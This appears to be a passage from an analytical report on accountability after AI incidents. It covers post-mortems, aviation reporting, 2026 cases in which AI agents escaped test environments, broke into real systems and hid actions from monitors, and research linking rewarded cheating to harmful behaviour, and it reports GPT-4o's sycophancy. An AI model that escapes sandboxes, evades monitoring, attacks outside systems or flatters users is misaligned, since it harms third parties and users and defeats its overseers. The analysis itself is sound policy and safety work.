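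Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which covers the system's first two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted. Immunity cannot be credited with the whole increase, because reporting became compulsory at the same time. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence that exposure deters people from reporting, since reporting was voluntary both before and after 1997.

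The Danish reports also revealed that aircraft were entering runways without permission, mostly on leisure flights at a single airport with a complicated layout. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The numbers are small and 2003 may have been an unusually bad year, but it is unlikely that cases fell because people had generally stopped reporting, since total reporting averaged slightly more than in 2002.

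Prosecution seems to deter reporting too, although the evidence is thinner. In 2000, Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal cites the Dutch air traffic control agency's experience afterwards as a sign that controllers had learned to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told the reporter Julian Moxon that prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture with few reports.

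These findings complicate the demand for OpenAI to publish its employees' reasoning from before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff who expect their words to be published may say less after the next incident. Leaving out names might not protect them, since a job title can identify someone on a small team. Denmark's regulator keeps individual reports secret and publishes an anonymous summary each year, along with what it did in response. An AI developer could do the same, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

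### Two AI post-mortems

OpenAI and Anthropic both published reviews of this kind in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, concerned an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

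OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training reward. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-release test measured it.

Automated evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, looked good. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because users had liked the model, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated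 evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The review does much of what Allspaw recommends. It explains why the launch seemed reasonable at the time, and it includes the testers' doubts even though they make the decision look worse. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the A/B results were good, which directly addresses the failure. Other promises were weaker. OpenAI said it would quickly improve its evaluations but published no owner, deadline or measure, and "improve" is one of the words that Google's chapter rejects as too vague. It also wrote that "we decided to launch the model" without saying which office made the decision.

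Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes something closer to an ordinary software outage. Three faults made the answers of its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, one fault sent some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

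The third fault illustrates a latent condition. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the software that selects likely words. Removing the workaround only exposed that bug, so blaming the engineer who removed it would have explained almost nothing about the fault.

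Anthropic was also frank about its slow response. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The company published the review on 17 September, the day it declared the incident over (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). The review names its writer and several people who helped, but not whoever made the faulty changes. Outsiders lose little from that omission. The omission in OpenAI's review is more serious because the central failure in that incident was a decision to launch.

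Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three new causes, including a decision to reduce how much Claude Code reasoned by default, which the company called "the wrong tradeoff". The 2025 bugs had not returned, but Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, although the company had promised more sensitive evaluations in 2025. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated the post-mortem but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything. The earlier review had evidently done more to fix particular bugs than to fix the general weakness that let them go unnoticed.

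Neither company's review can show whether avoiding blame made its employees more candid. That would require knowing what they said internally and what they would have said under threat of punishment.

### Whether the rule also protects executives

Critics object that a rule designed for nurses, pilots and engineers also protects the executives above them. An invented exchange in Google's later chapter shows how this could happen. A vice-president says that someone must have known beforehand that the plan was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer redirects the discussion to the more general question of whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. Google recommends this as a way to keep the meeting blameless. The new question is useful, but it leaves out who had the authority to act on the warning. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI did not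 answer the vice-president's version of the question.

Supporters can reply that Reason's theory draws attention to management. Latent conditions often begin with decisions about budgets, staffing or deadlines, and engineers will describe those decisions more freely if they do not fear reprisals. Executives also know things that no document records, such as why they discounted a warning, and they might refuse to talk without a lawyer if they are threatened.

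This is a good argument for letting everyone speak freely in a review, but a weaker one for sparing executives any consequences afterwards. Immunity is worth granting when it produces information an organisation could not otherwise get. A pilot or nurse is often the only witness to their own error, whereas a decision to launch a model usually leaves test results, messages and approvals behind. A launch decision is also more likely to be a calculated risk, Hollnagel's third case, which the prospect of a penalty could change. The Swiss cheese model fits such decisions less well because, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out, it draws attention to randomness instead of deliberate action.

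The evidence from Denmark does not cover executives either. The Danish rules apply to airline and private pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft mechanics and certified airports. They protect people who report promptly, so a manager who withheld a warning for weeks would not qualify for the same protection.

Just culture has limits. Even an organisation with a "no blame" policy cannot tolerate irresponsible or careless acts, according to SKYbrary's summary of GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a report by an aviation safety network. The air traffic controllers' union ATCEUC, whose members benefit from the protection, accepts that it should not cover wilful or significantly negligent acts. These limits are hard to reconcile with Google's advice to assume that everyone "did the right thing with the information they had". Reviewers who treat this as a fixed rule can never find anyone reckless,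 so it works only as a starting assumption that evidence can overturn.

A common way to draw the line is the substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether a comparable colleague in the same situation would have done the same. If so, the fault probably lies in the situation. The test works well for a controller with hundreds of peers and an established standard of practice. But a chief executive of an AI developer has only a handful of peers, who may all be under the same pressure to release models quickly. The test could then clear all of them of blame for a reckless industry-wide practice. This is close to the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway. It would be better to consider what a careful person with the same information and authority ought to have done, but that requires a judgment about proper conduct, which the original test was meant to avoid.

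Someone also has to apply the test. In Danish air traffic control, trained investigators keep the reporter's name from management except in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. Subordinates cannot realistically make that judgment about a chief executive, which is one reason to give serious cases to an outside body such as an accident board.

People can be protected from punishment and still lose their authority. Danish air traffic controllers who report an error may still have to retrain, work fewer positions or give up their certification if their employer doubts their competence. Employers do this for safety and, according to SKYbrary, never as a punishment. An AI developer could likewise remove an executive's power to approve launches after a serious misjudgment, without having to find that the executive was reckless.

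## The developers' case for disclosure, repair and voluntary pauses

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that developers should tell others what happened, repair their own systems and stop work when safety requires it. Neither company presents these measures as a substitute for law. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have pushed for government guardrails. But the companies chose the pauses of 2026 themselves, and mostly decided alone when to end them.

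### What the companies argue

Developers can observe things that an outside investigator cannot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity while it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately reproduced some of the bad behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did Anthropic's public models. Anthropic concluded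 that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to cause harm to complete a task. Outsiders could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's model and training environments, so they have to take much of the result on trust.

The experiment also supports the argument that disclosure helps everyone, because Anthropic based some of its simulations on details that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's disclosure had already prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Meta soon said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Later, while testing its own defences, OpenAI found that attackers could have run their own code by exploiting a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers released corrected versions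 after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times.

Fast disclosure can miss incidents, however. Anthropic says it relied on an automated search of its records partly because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A developer's first count of incidents should therefore be treated as provisional.

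The companies also say the whole industry shares the problem. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and expected other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

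The incidents at Anthropic and Meta partly support this. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to leave a closed environment. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, its models did not need to escape, because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The common problem was that both companies' models would do harm to finish a task. That does not explain why OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the tests on 27 June. If a company also uses a shared problem to explain its own decisions, it becomes less clear who is to blame for them.

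Finally, the companies argue that stopping work is a real penalty. OpenAI says that securing its research brought "great cost and delays". It gives no sum of money, but estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing is still needed after a pause ends. Amodei has described a six-week delay as very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks. Anthropic therefore distinguishes slowing down one company from pacing the whole field, which it says requires coordination between governments and industry and should be verifiable.

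### What the companies stopped

Most of the measures below concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. It follows pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The details come from the companies' own statements, except for the decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to OpenAI's flagship model. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

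| Measure | Length | Work affected | Who outside could verify it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Nobody named | OpenAI's decision, after security work |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | One reinforcement-learning run | Nobody named | OpenAI's decision |
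| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | METR and Redwood Research reviewed safeguards separately, but not the fixes | OpenAI's decision, after break-out tests and repairs |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | A public release planned for October | Nobody named | No end reported at the time |
| Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests | Over by 31 August | Tests of unreleased models | The testers, who would have noticed | New rules for testers |
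| Anthropic's training pause | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Nobody named | A new detector for escape attempts |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Its next model | Investors, but only through its share prospectus | Planned to end in January 2027 |

In August, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold but continued smaller-scale training, partly to gather evidence that the largest run would be safe. Separately, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools with internet access on its research computers. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which research could resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised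 to act if models' abilities outstripped safety work.

Anthropic at first took a different public position, saying on 14 August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. By 31 August it had disclosed that it had stopped higher-risk training for several weeks and had already resumed most of it. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out this contrast in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The dates suggest that the pause was already under way, or about to start, when Anthropic made its earlier statement. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since the company paused some training environments and not all work on a model. But readers of the first statement would probably have concluded that training was continuing as normal.

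OpenAI paused frontier model training on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, 22 days after the restart.

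OpenAI said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. This does not rule out routes that agents could exploit undetected with more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

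Some measures that interrupted developers' own work predate the incidents, so they cannot be consequences of them. In an effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. In April Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. OpenAI had done something similar on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, describes how the company suspended limited internal access to a model after noticing failures that its tests had missed. These measures are evidence that developers sometimes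 interrupt their own work without public pressure.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying explicitly that no incident had caused the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

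The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. These objections are fair, but the post also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. That risk makes this delay easier to believe than one announced only on a company's website, although no independent body checked it.

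### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adopts much of the developers' position. Six executives signed it: Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

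The accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Each company should have internal controls covering what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from accidentally breaking into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should assess them. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

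None of this is legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit points out that it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

The accord's only forum, in Bovens's sense, is part of the company being judged. An independent board committee can still have real power, since a board can dismiss a chief executive, but the accord does not call for the committee to impose consequences. The accord may also change little at OpenAI, which had already brought in outside evaluators and whose board already had a safety committee overseeing the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

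Not all the signatories regard the accord as sufficient. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord itself suggests that turning its commitments into law may make sense. Two months later, Amodei proposed going much further. Mathur reports that he wants companies to assess risks before training new models and regulators to have the power to block training and releases that pose unacceptable risks. A regulator with that power could have decided whether OpenAI's tests restarted on 7 July.

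### Whether reputation punishes

A developer might reply that soft sanctions are enough because customers and investors will desert a company that causes harm. Economists have tested this idea in other industries with event studies. They use past data to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, then compare this with what happened when bad news emerged:

abnormal return = r − (a + bm)

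Here r is the return on the company's shares, m is the return on the market, and a and b come from the earlier data. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 6% of its value on a day when its usual pattern predicts a fall of 1%. Its abnormal return is −5%, a loss of $500 million. If investors expect fines, damages and repairs to cost $200 million, those costs don't explain the other $300 million.

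In a fraud case, part of the fall in share price is a correction, because investors who believed false accounts had overpriced the shares. Researchers subtract the correction and attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning lower expected sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers. Their estimate of lost reputation therefore includes any cost they overlook.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US securities regulators had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times all legal penalties combined. When the truth emerged, companies lost each dollar by which they had inflated their market value, plus another $3.08. Of that $3.08, about $2.71 came from damaged reputation and $0.36 from legal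 penalties.

Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found something very different in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but these losses were about as large as their legal penalties. This left little to attribute to reputation, and Karpoff and his colleagues concluded that most of the punishment came from law and regulation.

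Together, the studies suggest that markets punish companies much more heavily for harming their customers and investors than for harming outsiders. This is probably because victims can punish a company only if it needs their money. Deceived investors can demand better terms or refuse to provide more money. People living beside a polluted river may never have bought anything from the polluter, and its customers may not care enough to leave.

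The Hugging Face incident mostly resembles the environmental cases. OpenAI's agents harmed another company, and OpenAI said the break-in had not affected its own products or its customers' data. On this reasoning, OpenAI's customers should worry more about the 53 ChatGPT images that its agents passed to outside sites, even though the break-in was the more serious security failure.

The comparison is imperfect because pollution usually reveals little about the quality of a factory's products, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's systems may make customers wonder what it would do in theirs. Customers have less reason to leave if they believe OpenAI's answer, which is that in later tests the model's tendency to compromise systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

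An event study is not possible for OpenAI because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange in July 2026. The available commercial figures come from press reports. *The Business Times* reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a figure OpenAI had not confirmed. The same day, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Seeking the higher valuation does not show that investors had agreed to it.

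These figures make it unlikely that customers abandoned OpenAI in large numbers, but they don't rule out damage to its reputation. If, for example, revenue reached $70 billion but would have reached $75 billion without the incident, then the incident cost OpenAI $5 billion a year even though revenue rose steeply. OpenAI also released a new flagship model in September, which may have attracted customers regardless of the incident. The two revenue figures also may not measure exactly the same thing.

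Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would not solve this problem, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks, so neither shows how a developer without an incident would have fared. Those incidents also left customers who wanted to punish OpenAI with fewer alternatives that had not disclosed a similar problem.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since 19 November. They rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement about pretraining, according to techtrenches.dev. The blog takes this as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day. A bigger problem is that an event study measures the effect of news, and the prospectus had disclosed a delay a month earlier, so investors may already have taken the delay into account.

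### Whether the pauses are ceremonial

OpenAI's pauses delayed training, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra changed a release date, if the reports are correct. The new monitoring also uses computing power that OpenAI could otherwise have used for research. Critics can fairly call a response ceremonial if it leaves decisions, jobs and budgets unchanged, but that description does not fit these pauses well.

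The clearest change is in how OpenAI responded to warnings. On 27 June, staff advised letting the tests continue. In September, after a model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. This was a real use of its power to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend having independent observers present, but nobody has reported that any were.

Anthropic's measures also pass part of the test. The company published results that reflect badly on its own controls, including the share of its training environments that were faulty, and admitted that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about them. But its delay to pretraining is not evidence of how it responds to failure, since Amodei denies that any incident prompted the delay.

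OpenAI has published less information that could reveal failures in its new controls. It could, for instance, publish how many serious alerts it receives and how often responders meet its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. The statement on restarting in October, as The Tribune quotes it, describes the tests and repairs but not who approved the restart. OpenAI also omitted this from its account of 7 July, and in August it promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

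## The case for holding management answerable

OpenAI has not said who approved its restarts. Omissions like this lead some critics to want named managers to answer for such decisions before a body that can penalise them. Otherwise, they argue, the blame falls on the machine, a junior employee or an outside contractor, none of whom decides how the company runs its tests.

### Blaming the machine

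In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding anyone answerable for harm involving computers. The first is Thompson's problem of many hands. Another is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes the harm they do seem like nobody's fault. Software companies also claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Finally, people blame the computer, as a bank clerk might when explaining a wrong balance. Nissenbaum thought this excuse tempting because computers do work that people used to do, so they seem to take over the responsibility as well.

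The excuse is more plausible for an agent than for a bank's computer, since nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Stephanie Nguyen and Erie Meyer, former chief technologists of two US consumer-protection agencies, still reject it in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), written with Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar. They argue that an agent's output results from human decisions, because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits. An investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved is asking the question the company prefers. The likely answer is that something new and unforeseeable happened, which is also what a company would argue in its defence.

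In a report for Princeton University, the same four writers propose treating such incidents as "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. An investigator would treat the incident much like an explosion at a chemical plant, examining the alarms, the valves and the manager's decision to restart the line as well as the chemistry. Applied to OpenAI, this approach produces a 64-day sequence of management failures, from the first staff observation on 26 May to the shutdown of the last model copy on 29 July.

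The essay's sequence of events is broadly right, but its account is in places harsher than the evidence supports. In their entry for 27 June, for example, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. These appear to be METR's figures for July, when agents were using a second message board, so they don't show what responders could have seen in June. They also write that the tests "allowed" agents to reach the open web. OpenAI let some training runs browse the internet under central controls, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out by exploiting a software flaw.

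Their main complaint has more support, because OpenAI's description of the incident did change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page updated from July to September, explains that the company at first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue but later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Companies usually have a department responsible for security and established standards for judging its work, but OpenAI says the field has no clear standard even for reporting misalignment. Reclassifying the incident as misalignment therefore makes it harder to say who fell short. The new description may also be more accurate, so the change is not evidence of bad faith.

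Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC on 21 September that the Hugging Face breach "is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Six days earlier, he had told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). According to Pringle (2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*), he also refused to give developers a "liability shield" and said they could slow down whenever they wanted.

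This position suits an administration that prefers to leave safety to the companies. Bessent also blamed "management" but didn't name a manager or propose a penalty for one. The liability he described would normally fall on OpenAI as a company.

Academics had disagreed about the word "rogue" since the week of OpenAI's disclosure. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, in effect argued that the autonomy was real, and the greatest he had seen from a language model in a hacking operation. Both can be right. Shea-Blymyer compared the test to telling a student to behave as badly as possible, locking the door and leaving for the weekend. In that comparison, the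 student broke out, but someone else chose the instructions and the lock, and decided to leave. Cools also claimed that the agents had followed their prompt, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the prompt.

It is less clear that the vocabulary has misled investigators. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues complain that much of the public language around the official inquiries describes the agents as rogue. Yet the inquiries they list, by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, are examining companies' conduct, and California has since called the intrusion foreseeable in its lawsuit. The framing could still do harm by affecting which evidence investigators request. Transcripts of the agents' reasoning would show how the agents found Hugging Face, but investigators would need internal messages and approvals to learn why OpenAI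 resumed the tests.

### Blaming the nearest worker

A company can also admit human error but attribute it to someone low in the hierarchy. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. This person typically has formal responsibility for the system but little control over what it does.

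On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot prosecute anyone, published its findings in November 2019.

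The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving.

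The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She was alone because Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two to one the previous autumn. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The table lists the causes the board identified and what happened to each party.

| Party | The NTSB's finding | Legal outcome |
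|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she did not watch the road because her phone distracted her | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber's self-driving division | Contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency, all resulting from a poor safety culture | A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in March 2019. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber settled with relatives of Herzberg |
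| Arizona's transport department | Contributed through insufficient oversight of testing | No prosecution |
| Herzberg | Contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired | None |

Uber's managers don't appear in the table because the NTSB attributed the company's failures to the division as a whole. No manager faced charges, and the prosecutor cleared the company eight months before the NTSB published its findings.

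Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was her job and the NTSB listed her inattention first among the causes. But Uber had given her a task that predictably makes people lose concentration, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and seldom checked how she was coping. The only criminal penalty went to an employee who could not change any of these conditions. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

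OpenAI's on-call staff could end up in a similar position. They advised against stopping the tests on 27 June, while OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. A reader could easily conclude that the staff made the mistake and their superiors were merely uninformed, even though the staff probably had no say in the wider design. For instance, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same password for the internal software service, and agents used that password to build their first message board without having to exploit any flaw. OpenAI has not publicly blamed the on-call staff, whereas xAI has attributed faults in its chatbot to an employee.

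### Blaming the contractor

In several incidents in 2026, developers could blame another company. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, tests how well AI models can hack. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular typically tells a model that it is in a safe test environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. A mistake in the settings left some of these environments connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems. The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face incident.

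Anthropic gave the most detailed account. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had compromised three organisations in total. In four of those six runs, an invented company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's database and continued after finding evidence that the system was real.

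In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library used by Python programmers, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model had considered whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it wasn't, partly because it took the 2026 date on the computer's clock as a sign that the environment was staged. In the last run, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 other systems and broke into one.

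The companies described the common fault differently. Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding" with Irregular (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), which suggests that both sides contributed. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, its contractor (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Irregular told Pardesi and Dey that Meta's case involved exactly the same problem as Anthropic's, and that no model had escaped from a closed environment. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, admitted that Irregular had made an error but placed part of the blame on the models built by Meta and the other developers, saying they had compounded the error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

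Disclosure was just as fragmented. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later said it had told all four developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic announced its incidents on 30 July, but Google did not disclose its own until about seven weeks later. When Martin asked Irregular in early August whether other clients had been affected, the company declined to answer, although by its own later account it already knew about Google. Confidentiality terms may have prevented it from saying so. Irregular published a post-mortem on 14 August without giving a total number of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, dismissed it as heavy on "marketing spin".

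Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why the developers failed to notice what happened next. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records, which it began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. Either company could also have done a simple check before a test that would have exposed the fault, by trying to open an outside website from the machine that would run the test.

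The developers and their contractor, Irregular, should share responsibility. Irregular can be liable for the faulty settings, while a manager at Anthropic or Meta answers for whether anyone checked them. The developers also trained the models that kept attacking after encountering signs that their targets were real, and no contractor could answer for that training.

### Deciding in advance who will answer

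The simplest legal response is to make the company pay. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes treating advanced AI like dynamite blasting. American courts impose strict liability for blasting, so a company is generally liable for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under that rule, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

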